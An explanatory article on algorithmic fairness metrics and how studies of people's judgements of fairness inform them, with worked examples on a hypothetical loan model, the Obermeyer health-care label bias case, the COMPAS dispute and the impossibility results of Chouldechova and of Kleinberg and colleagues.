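# Fairness metrics and stakeholder judgements: how studies of affected people help decide what counts as fair in an AI system

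## Fairness metrics and people's judgements of fairness

Algorithmic fairness research examines whether automated predictions treat individuals and groups justly. The field developed mostly within computer science, where researchers created fairness metrics, which are quantities that a programmer can compute from a model's output. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) count more than twenty popular metrics in *EARN Fairness*. In a separate line of work, researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and experience computer systems, ask people what they consider fair. They ask both the people whose loans, jobs or benefits depend on a model and the staff who work with it.

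Anyone who wants to check a model for fairness has to pick a metric, and experts do not agree on which metric suits which use. The choice is also not purely technical. Narayanan (2018), in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, describes the definitions as attempts to make technical sense of a shifting social idea, and therefore as value-laden. How far the views of affected people should settle the choice is also disputed.

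### One loan model, two groups of applicants

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans and uses it to flag applicants who are likely to repay. The bank lends to everyone the model flags and refuses the rest. One hundred older and one hundred younger people apply. Age is the protected attribute, which means that the law or the model's designers forbid unfair treatment based on it.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
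|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would repay (true positives) | 54 | 36 |
| Not flagged, would repay (false negatives) | 6 | 4 |
| Flagged, would default (false positives) | 18 | 12 |
| Not flagged, would default (true negatives) | 22 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

In this example, a positive prediction benefits the applicant, who gets a loan, and a false positive hurts the lender. In criminal justice or welfare fraud detection, a positive prediction usually marks someone as a risk, so a false positive hurts that person.

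The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome actually occurs. Here, 60 of the 100 older applicants and 40 of the 100 younger ones would repay. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of actual negatives (people who would default) whom the model wrongly classifies as positive. It is 45% for older applicants (18 of 40) and 20% for younger applicants (12 of 60). The false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), is the share of actual positives (people who would repay) whom the model wrongly classifies as negative. It is 10% in both groups.

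Group fairness metrics require a share of this kind to be equal across groups. Let $Y=1$ mean that an applicant would repay, let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the model flags the applicant, and let $A$ be the applicant's group. Then $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$ is the share of group $a$ that the model flags.

| Metric | Must be the same for every group $a$ | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$ | 72% | 48% |
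| Conditional statistical parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid L=l, A=a)$, for each value $l$ of the legitimate features $L$ | 90% with a permanent job, 30% without | 90% with a permanent job, 30% without |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)$ | 90% | 90% |
| Equalized odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)$, for both $y=1$ and $y=0$ | 90% and 45% | 90% and 20% |
| Predictive parity | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a)$ | 75% | 75% |

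Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, compares only approval rates. The bank fails it by 24 percentage points. Real audits rarely demand exact equality, so they need a threshold. Luo and colleagues cite 0.8 as a pivotal ratio between groups' rates in US law, and the bank's ratio is about 0.67.

Conditional statistical parity compares only people who share the same legitimate features $L$, such as credit history or employment status. Suppose 70 of the older applicants hold a permanent job and only 30 of the younger ones do. The bank lends to 90% of applicants with such a job and 30% of those without, whatever their age, so it passes. This result depends on treating employment status as legitimate. A reader who thinks employers unfairly shut young people out of permanent jobs will find the pass unconvincing, because $L$ then includes a feature that reflects that unfairness.

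Equal opportunity requires only that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in each group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, a condition some researchers treat as a separate metric called predictive equality. The bank satisfies equal opportunity but fails equalized odds, because older applicants who would default get a loan more than twice as often as younger applicants who would default. Predictive parity, which some studies call the outcome test, requires that the same share of borrowers repay in each group. The bank satisfies it, since three quarters of borrowers repay in each group.

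The metrics also differ in the data they need. A bank can compute demographic parity from its decisions alone. Predictive parity also requires records of whether the people who got loans repaid them. Equal opportunity and equalized odds require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a bank never observes. Researchers often work around this gap by using old datasets in which everyone has a label. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) used the German Credit data, which has 1,000 records from 1994, each with about twenty attributes and a label of good or bad credit. They trained a standard statistical classifier on 90% of the records and checked it for discrimination by gender. They found the same classifier fair under some definitions and unfair under others. Some of the main criteria cannot all be met at once except in special circumstances.

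Most models produce a score before they produce a yes or no, and calibration applies to the score. Among people with the same score $s$, the outcome should occur as often as the score indicates, in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s$$

Under calibration, if the bank's model gives applicants a score of 0.7, about 70% of the older ones and about 70% of the younger ones should repay. Some studies use a looser version, which requires only that the average outcome at a given score match between groups. Calibration has to hold at each score separately, whereas predictive parity pools everyone above the cut-off.

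Unawareness requires the prediction to be a function $\hat{Y}=f(X)$ of features $X$ that do not include the protected attribute $A$. It is the easiest criterion to satisfy and probably the weakest. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the approach naive because other features carry the same information indirectly. For example, the length of a person's credit history is a reasonably good indicator of their age.

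Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. One way to measure it is consistency. For each of $n$ applicants, an auditor finds the $k$ most similar others, the set $N_k(i)$, and compares the applicant's prediction with their average:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)}\hat{y}_j\right|$$

An approved applicant contributes a gap of 0.8 if four of their five nearest neighbours were refused. A model that treats every applicant exactly like their neighbours scores 1. Somebody has to decide what makes two applicants similar, and most of the moral judgement in the metric lies in that decision.

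Counterfactual fairness compares a person with an imagined version of the same person in another group. For an applicant with features $x$ in group $a$, the prediction should have the same probability had the group been $a'$:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}=1 \mid X=x, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}=1 \mid X=x, A=a)$$

This test requires more than changing the age on the form, because an older version of a 22-year-old applicant would also have a longer credit history and perhaps a higher salary. The auditor needs a causal model of everything age affects, and people can reasonably dispute any such model.

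An auditor can also apply the group metrics to combinations of attributes, such as young women or older immigrants, because a model may treat women and young people acceptably on average and still treat young women badly. But as the number of combinations grows, there is less data for each one. Ferrara shows that a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small subgroups, where chance alone produces large gaps, and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara instead proposes a statistical test that accounts for the size of the group and treats the result as inconclusive when there is too little data.

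### What people judge when they judge fairness

Psychologists and organizational researchers sorted fairness judgements into kinds well before anyone applied the idea to machine learning. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) adopts three of these kinds. Distributive justice concerns whether outcomes follow an accepted norm for sharing things out: equity (roughly, to each according to merit or contribution), equality, or need. Procedural justice concerns how the decision is made, including whether the process is transparent, consistent and impartial. Interactional justice concerns how the decision-maker treats the person, above all whether the person receives an adequate explanation and respect.

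A refused applicant might have complaints of any of these kinds. She might think that young people get too few loans. She might accept the overall numbers but object that the bank counted her postcode against her. Or she might accept both the numbers and the use of her postcode, but be angry that nobody at the bank could tell her why she was refused.

The group metrics belong almost entirely to distributive justice. Lindermayr and colleagues see an affinity between demographic parity and the equality norm, since both oppose outcomes that differ by group membership. Equal opportunity and conditional statistical parity are closer to the equity norm, if ability to repay counts as a kind of merit. Need is harder to place because none of the formulas includes it. It enters only if the designers choose need as the outcome $Y$ that the model predicts.

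Fairness metrics cover procedural justice unevenly. Unawareness restricts what the bank may consider, and consistency requires it to treat like cases alike. Outcome metrics can still miss many differences in treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group because of one feature and penalizes it because of another, so that the two biases cancel and approval rates come out equal. To detect this, Ferrara and co-workers calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then train a second model to predict the protected attribute from those contributions alone. If it does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. This method extends measurement to procedure, but it does not measure whether an applicant can see her data, correct it or appeal.

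None of the metrics corresponds to interactional justice. Lindermayr and colleagues expect formal criteria to fail most on respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. They also expect people to judge a system by their own idea of how it works, which may be wrong. Their paper is an early conceptual one without data, so both points are plausible hypotheses.

### The model inside its setting

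The best-known account of what fairness metrics leave out is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). It starts from the observation that computer scientists learn in their first course to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore the rest, and that fairness metrics are built the same way. But a lending model works only together with loan officers, applicants, regulators and the bank's rules, a combination of technical and social parts called a sociotechnical system. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of whole systems like employment or criminal justice, and that attributing it to the software alone is a category error. They name five traps that follow from this error.

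The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. A US court may use a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing, but the outcome that matters to the defendant is the judge's decision on release, bail or jail. A vendor can promise that its thresholds keep racial disparity below some percentage. If the judge departs from the thresholds in some cases, the promise no longer describes what happens to defendants, and if her departures are biased, it may be worthless.

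Programmers also value code that they can reuse. The same machine-learning code can be used to predict repeat offending, loan default or poor job performance, because each task involves sorting cases into two classes. The portability trap is the mistake of assuming that a fairness solution designed for one of these settings will also suit another. Selbst and colleagues think that even two court districts may differ too much to share a solution.

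The formalism trap concerns the definitions themselves. Procedure matters in law: an employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but one who fires the same person for another reason may not, even though the outcome is identical. The 80% rule from US employment law is only a first step, so in a hiring case a ratio like the bank's two thirds would open the inquiry. The employer may then show that its test was job-related and necessary for the business, and the worker may show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. The consequences of an error also depend on context. A false negative in a résumé filter ends a candidate's chances and a false positive gives the firm an extra interview to conduct, while a false positive at a bail hearing can keep someone in jail. People also contest what fairness means through courts, legislation and campaigns,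 so writing one definition into code means taking a side in an ongoing dispute.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion by a private company. A score that measures dangerousness can push a court towards locking people up and away from rehabilitation, because dangerousness is the factor with a number. The last trap, the solutionism trap, is failing to consider that the best answer may not involve technology. Selbst and colleagues suggest working through the traps in reverse, starting with whether to build the tool at all.

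They argue from examples and earlier studies of technology, and do not measure how often the traps do harm. They concede that nobody can model an entire society, and settle for drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element. In the most pointed passage for HCI, they warn that the people subject to these systems often have little voice, and that researchers can become "accidental kingmakers" by listening to whichever groups they already know.

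A US health-care algorithm shows how much can go wrong outside the frame. In *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, a summary of the traps on a UNICEF site, Nolan treats the framing trap as a question of whether the outcome variable is a proxy for what one actually wants, and in this algorithm it was. Hospitals use commercial software to find patients with complex conditions for programmes that give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score some 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used tool's inputs, outputs and objective, along with the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for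 the programme, and the software referred those above the 55th to their doctor for consideration.

The tool did not use race, and its predictions of the next year's medical costs were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The tool therefore appeared fair on two of the criteria above. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health instead of their costs, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

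The disparity arose because Black patients received less care than White patients with similar needs. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and distrust of the health system and doctors' biases may also reduce care. The tool therefore underestimated Black patients' needs even when it predicted their costs accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a tool without the health gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

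Researchers call this label bias. The error is in $Y$, which equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all assume is correct. Doctors corrected little of this error. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if the sickest among them had been selected.

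Changing the label that the model predicted had a larger effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The excess was 48,772 conditions, and a label that combined health and cost cut it to 7,758, or by 84%. This was an experiment, and the researchers described using the label in a future version of the product as a goal, so the 84% doesn't show what happened to patients' actual care. A later study, *Detecting,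 Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, applied a method for choosing among labels to the same case and found that it could identify the less biased label using a sample of 1,024 patients.

### How researchers ask

No patient could easily have noticed this disparity, because it appears only when someone compares thousands of records. Statistical analysis can therefore detect it better than any interview could. But people can judge whether cost was ever an acceptable stand-in for illness, and they can describe what it is like to be affected by the system.

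HCI researchers began to collect such accounts in earnest around 2018. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) observed that most earlier work prescribed how fair decisions ought to be made. They instead surveyed people to describe how people judge fairness. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) studied perceptions of justice in algorithmic decisions in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, presented at that year's main HCI conference.

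The most open-ended of the early studies, *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Woodruff, Fox and colleagues, 2018), took place at Google. In 2016 the researchers recruited 44 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area from groups that American society has marginalized by race or class. Each participant attended one of five five-hour workshops, and 11 also gave a follow-up interview. They discussed three scenarios: a news site that showed a man advertisements for better-paid jobs than it showed a woman, search suggestions that portrayed Black men and children as criminals, and a restaurant app that left out businesses in high-crime neighbourhoods. For each scenario, they spent ten minutes working out what they would do if they were in charge at the company.

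Most participants had never heard of algorithmic unfairness. When they learned of it, they immediately connected it to traffic stops, shop staff who followed them around, and lost jobs. They objected to predictions based on group membership. "It's not accurate if you're just basing it on a group," one said, which is close to the idea behind individual fairness. They reacted most strongly to the search suggestions, where the metrics above can't be applied because no loan or job is being allocated. Most saw small percentage gaps between groups, which those metrics do measure, as natural and harmless. Scholars have argued that small gaps add up over a lifetime of decisions, so people might change their minds about this with more information. Participants blamed unrepresentative programmers, prejudice among the public and the news media, and rarely mentioned training data. Most expected companies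 to fix the problem whatever its source.

Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. The sample was not representative and included no privileged groups for comparison. All the researchers were college-educated European-Americans. The researchers used the term "algorithmic discrimination" in the sessions because, in their experience, people take "fairness" to mean little more than equality, and this wording may have shaped the answers. The sessions took place in a Google building and participants knew who was running the study, which could have made them more or less critical of the company.

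A study like this can establish that a concern exists and the reasons for it, but finding out how common the concern is requires a survey. Plane and colleagues had carried out one on job advertisements that targeted people by race, using a panel with demographics close to the US census. Almost half of their respondents saw a moderate or severe problem, and Black respondents rated it as more severe. Researchers can also use a survey to vary one detail of a scenario at a time and measure the effect. However, respondents can answer only the questions the survey's designers thought to ask, and a questionnaire about advertisements would never have revealed the anger over search suggestions.

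In interviews, people can explain their answers, and the interviewer can find out whether two people who give the same answer mean the same thing. Co-design, in which participants help to design a system or its measures, produces proposals and reveals the assumptions behind them. Many of the workshop participants suggested that staff should check content by hand, which showed that they imagined far smaller systems than the real ones. Opinions also develop in a group as people argue, and it is difficult to separate a considered view from the influence of a facilitator or a persuasive participant.

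Results from different methods do not always agree. Participants in the workshops tended to trust human decisions over algorithmic ones, which appears to contradict the survey by Plane and colleagues. Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the difference in populations may explain this. That is possible, but the studies also differed in scenario, wording and format, and the two studies alone cannot establish which difference mattered.

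Researchers who want to know which metric people prefer can explain the metrics and ask directly, or they can infer the preference from an easier task, such as choosing between two models, dividing a sum of money among borrowers, or labelling decisions as unfair. Luo and colleagues favour direct explanation. They argue that inference spares people the mathematics but hides the metric from the person whose preference is being studied. If someone picks a model because it makes fewer mistakes overall, the study may count that person as a supporter of equalized odds.

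## Criminal risk scores: why fairness metrics conflict

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk-scoring tool used in American courts, was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and judges consult it when they decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally accurate for Black and White defendants. Both sides had figures to support their claims, and within a year several groups of researchers had shown how that could happen. When two groups have different base rates of reoffending, no imperfect tool can meet both sides' standards of fairness.

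### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. They counted someone as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offence within two years. These offences included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the story that presented the results. A separate analysis counted only rearrests for murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery or aggravated assault, which the reporters classed as violent. In both analyses, they treated a score that Northpointe labels medium or high as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

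| | Any rearrest: Black | Any rearrest: White | Violent rearrest: Black | Violent rearrest: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 | 3,178 | 2,265 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 38% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 38% | 63% |
| Flagged defendants with a rearrest | 63% | 59% | 21% | 17% |

ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest of any kind, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants. Among those who did have a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. When the reporters counted only high scores (8 to 10) as flags, the false positive rates for any rearrest fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants.

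Northpointe pointed to the last row. Flagged defendants of both races were rearrested for any offence at about the same rate, so COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity. Other critics of the story found that COMPAS also passed a calibration test. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the same data and confirmed both sides' figures for any rearrest. The scores were approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but error rates differed between the races across the range of cut-offs.

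*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a flaw in the data. ProPublica had left out people it could not follow for two full years, but kept them if they had been rearrested. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of any rearrest from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the table's base rates and predictive values for any rearrest are too high. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main complaint still holds.

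### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova explained the pattern with one equation. It applies to a group of $N$ people, a share $p$ of whom will be arrested again. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who are arrested again.

The group contains $pN$ people with a future arrest, and the tool misses a share FNR of them. The number of true positives is therefore

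$$TP = pN(1-\text{FNR})$$

Among flagged people, true positives make up a share PPV and false positives the rest, so

$$FP = TP \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

The false positive rate divides these false positives by the $(1-p)N$ people who will have no new arrest:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. A tool with predictive parity can therefore equalize either false positive rates or false negative rates between such groups, but not both. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a judge's hunch.

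In ProPublica's data, the odds of any rearrest, $p/(1-p)$, are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, this difference would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested White defendants. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable for a tool with predictive parity, but they did not determine this particular split between the two kinds of error.

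To illustrate the trade-off with rounder numbers, suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 25%. In both groups, the positive predictive value (PPV) is 75% and the false negative rate (FNR) is 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a new arrest | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 50 |
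| Missed | 200 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 6.7% (50 of 750) |

A court that wants a false positive rate of 20% in both groups has to wrongly flag 150 people in Group B instead of 50. It can't also keep PPV at 75%, because that would require 450 true positives and only 250 people in Group B would have a new arrest. The court can reach the 20% rate by lowering Group B's cut-off. If one in three people just below the current cut-off would have a new arrest, the court has to flag 150 more people, 50 correctly and 100 wrongly. Flags in Group B are then correct 57% of the time, compared with 75% in Group A, and Group B's false negative rate falls to 20%.

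The court could instead lower Group A's false positive rate to 6.7%. If it keeps PPV at 75%, it can flag only 133 people in that group, 100 of them correctly. It then misses 400 of the 500 people who are later arrested, twice as many as before.

Demographic parity, which requires equal flagging rates, conflicts more directly with the difference in base rates. If the court flags 400 people in each group, at least 150 of those in Group B are false positives, because the tool should flag only 250 people in that group. If the court flags 200 in each, it misses at least 300 of the 500 people it should flag in Group A. Chouldechova set demographic parity aside as hard to justify for predicting recidivism.

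Leaving the error rates unequal can also harm people. Chouldechova calculated the effect for a simple hypothetical policy in which flagged people get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people with no new arrest, the difference in average penalty between groups equals the gap in false positive rates times the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If a flag added 12 months, then at the false positive rates ProPublica found for any rearrest, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two and a half months more on average than White defendants with none. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, and a false positive may then benefit the person flagged.

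### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
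- Balance for the negative class: people who will not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal false negative and false positive rates from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof adds up the scores in each group in two ways. Let group $t$ have $N_t$ people and base rate $p_t$. Under calibration, 100 people with a score of 0.7 have scores that sum to 70, and 70 of them have the outcome. The same match holds at every score, so the scores of the whole group sum to the number of people with the outcome, $p_tN_t$. Now let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. Under the balance conditions, $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups. The total is then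 also $(1-p_t)N_tx + p_tN_ty$. Setting the two totals equal and dividing by $N_t$ gives

$$(1-p_t)x + p_ty = p_t, \quad\text{or}\quad x = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}(1-y)$$

For Group A this is $x = 1-y$, and for Group B it is $x = (1-y)/3$. Both equations hold only if $y=1$ and $x=0$. Scores range from 0 to 1, so everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone without it must score 0, which is perfect prediction.

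If the base rates are equal, the two equations become one, and many pairs of $x$ and $y$ satisfy it. The simplest solution gives everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't distinguish between people. Equal base rates make the conditions compatible but don't guarantee that a score meets them, since a calibrated score may still separate people better in one group than in the other.

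Neither exception is much help to courts. COMPAS's predictions were far from perfect. ProPublica found that the tool correctly ranked two random defendants by their risk of a new arrest about 64% of the time. The result also holds however the scores are produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies to human decision-makers as much as to software.

Weakening calibration doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict. Some philosophers have proposed base rate tracking, which only requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. Under the balance conditions, the gap in average scores is $(p_1-p_2)(y-x)$. For this to equal $p_1-p_2$, $y-x$ has to be 1, which again requires perfect prediction.

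Perfect prediction resolves the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, but it does not produce demographic parity when base rates differ. A tool that never made a mistake would flag 500 people (50%) in Group A and 250 (25%) in Group B. To flag equal shares, it would have to misclassify some people. Imperfect calibrated scores also conflict with demographic parity, because each group's average score equals its base rate. The balance conditions also rule out equal average scores when base rates differ, unless $x=y$, meaning that people with the outcome score no higher on average than people without it.

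Similar conflicts arise in decisions with more than two options. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, studied services for homeless households, such as emergency shelter and rapid rehousing. They compared how much each group gained over its worst available service with how far it fell short of its best one. Suppose the best service, compared with the worst one, would raise the chance of a lasting exit from homelessness by 30 points for families with children and by 10 points for other households. If a city gives each group a gain of 5 points, families fall 25 points short of their best option and other households fall 5 points short. In the records of a real homeless system, the allocation favoured households with children by one measure and households without children by the other.

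### Near-equality and separate outputs

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few auditors ask for it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the situation must approach perfect prediction or equal base rates as the allowed violations shrink towards zero. This leaves open how much a moderate tolerance would ease the conflict between metrics.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, varied PPV and the two error rates in steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfied Chouldechova's identity. When these metrics had to be exactly equal between groups, there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When the metrics could differ by up to 10 points, there were 199,314. With a 5-point margin, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and Bell and colleagues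 report that base-rate gaps of 10 to 15 points are common.

The 12-point Broward gap for any rearrest is within that range. COMPAS isn't one of the tools they tested, but the identity shows what a 5-point margin would involve. A tool could have a PPV of 63.5% for Black defendants and 58.5% for White ones, close to the real figures. If it caught 49% of the Black defendants with a future arrest and 54% of the White ones, the false positive rates would be about 30% and 25%. All three gaps would then be within 5 points. COMPAS caught 72% and 52%, so this tool would miss many more future arrests among Black defendants. The real scores might not allow this combination, because a higher cut-off for one group also changes how often its flags are correct.

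The experiments that Bell and colleagues ran on real data have a similar limit. They took five datasets on school tests, loans, diabetes and other outcomes, defined 16 prediction tasks, and searched for lists of people that satisfied the constraints. Because the search used the true outcomes, it showed that suitable lists exist, but a model that has to predict those outcomes might not find them. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates for women and men were 21% and 24%, lists of every size they tried satisfied the constraints. For a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% and 45%, only lists of 5% to 10% of the patients did. For two school tests no list did, although the base rates in one of them were only a few percentage points apart (4% and 11%). Grouping people by combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, tends to widen the gaps in base rates and leave fewer solutions.

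Another way out is to ask for calibration and equal error rates from different outputs. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated and the final classification to have equal error rates, with the same cut-off for everyone. The worked example shows how this is possible. Suppose the tool flags 300 people in Group B, 150 of them correctly, so that both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. Now give each person the rate of new arrests among people with the same flag in their own group:

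| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged people | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Score of everyone else | 0.33 | 0.14 |

These scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.4 produces equal error rates. Predictive parity still fails, as Chouldechova's identity implies, so a judge who sees only the label "high risk" learns less about a person in Group B. The tool also wrongly flags 100 more people in Group B than it did at the start, without correctly flagging any more.

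Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm looks for the most accurate solution of this kind. On the Broward data, it removed the racial gap in error rates for any rearrest and kept the scores calibrated. However, it has to move some people between scores at random, and it finds no solution if the data are too uninformative. In a lending simulation, the researchers aimed for equal opportunity between people with more and less education, and 72.7% of creditworthy applicants in each group got loans. When they only left out sensitive features, the shares fell to 60.3% and 51.8%, and the lender also did worse.

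Even weaker fairness requirements are hard for a single score to meet. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, a 2025 paper, describes an earlier result by Pleiss and colleagues that a calibrated score can match only one kind of error rate across groups, and even that essentially requires randomizing some predictions. The paper calls this "intuitively disturbing". In criminal risk scoring, a defendant could stay in jail because of a random draw.

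### Are unequal error rates unfair?

These workarounds are worth their drawbacks only if fairness requires meeting both demands. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that fairness does not require equal false positive rates. Long imagines a teacher who grades two class sections by the same standard. In each section, 80% of the papers that get a B deserve it. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them to papers that deserve an A, and 20 Bs in Section 2, 4 of them to papers that deserve an A. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A get a B in Section 1 (2 of 20), compared with 40% in Section 2 (4 of 10).

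A student in Section 2 whose paper is graded wrongly can complain about the mistake. But Long thinks the student can't also complain about being in Section 2, because the teacher would have applied the same standard to the same paper in Section 1. The higher error rate in Section 2 comes from the other papers in the section.

In Long's view, the fairness of a decision depends on its threshold, the level of risk at which a court detains someone. The threshold should reflect how bad it is to detain a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. If both errors are equally bad for everyone, everyone should face the same threshold. With miscalibrated scores, a judge can break this rule without realizing it. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for White defendants and 60% for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with that score is holding Black defendants at a lower level of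 risk. Equalizing false positive rates usually means detaining people in the group with the lower base rate at a lower level of risk, regardless of how detention affects them. Long accepts that different thresholds may be right if detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, but the justification would be that damage, not the base rates. Long does not go as far as calling the use of COMPAS fair.

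*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) considers a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. It proves that if the college's admissions policy has to meet common fairness criteria, some other policy would almost always do better on both goals.

The philosopher Brian Hedden takes the case against statistical criteria further, with an example about people who hold coins. In a version with simple numbers, half the people in Room 1 have coins that land heads 90% of the time, and the other half have coins that land heads 10% of the time. In Room 2 the chances are 60% and 40%. A predictor reads each coin's true chance from a label and predicts heads if that chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could predict better. Yet both error rates are 10% in Room 1 and 40% in Room 2, and a prediction of heads is correct 90% of the time in Room 1 and 60% in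 Room 2. Of the statistical criteria, the predictor meets only calibration. The base rates are equal, so something other than base rates can make error rates differ. And if 60% of the people in Room 1 held the 90% coins, Room 1 would have the higher base rate but the lower false positive rate. Long's claim that the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate is therefore too strong, although it fits the Broward data.

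According to a reply to Hedden, summarized on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, the criteria aren't necessary for fairness in every system, but the coin case doesn't carry over to most automated decisions today, and the criteria might be necessary for some widely used systems. One obvious difference is that the label on a coin gives its true chance, whereas COMPAS estimates a person's risk from other people's records, and the estimate may be cruder for one group than for another. Unequal error rates can be a sign of this, even if they aren't unfair in themselves.

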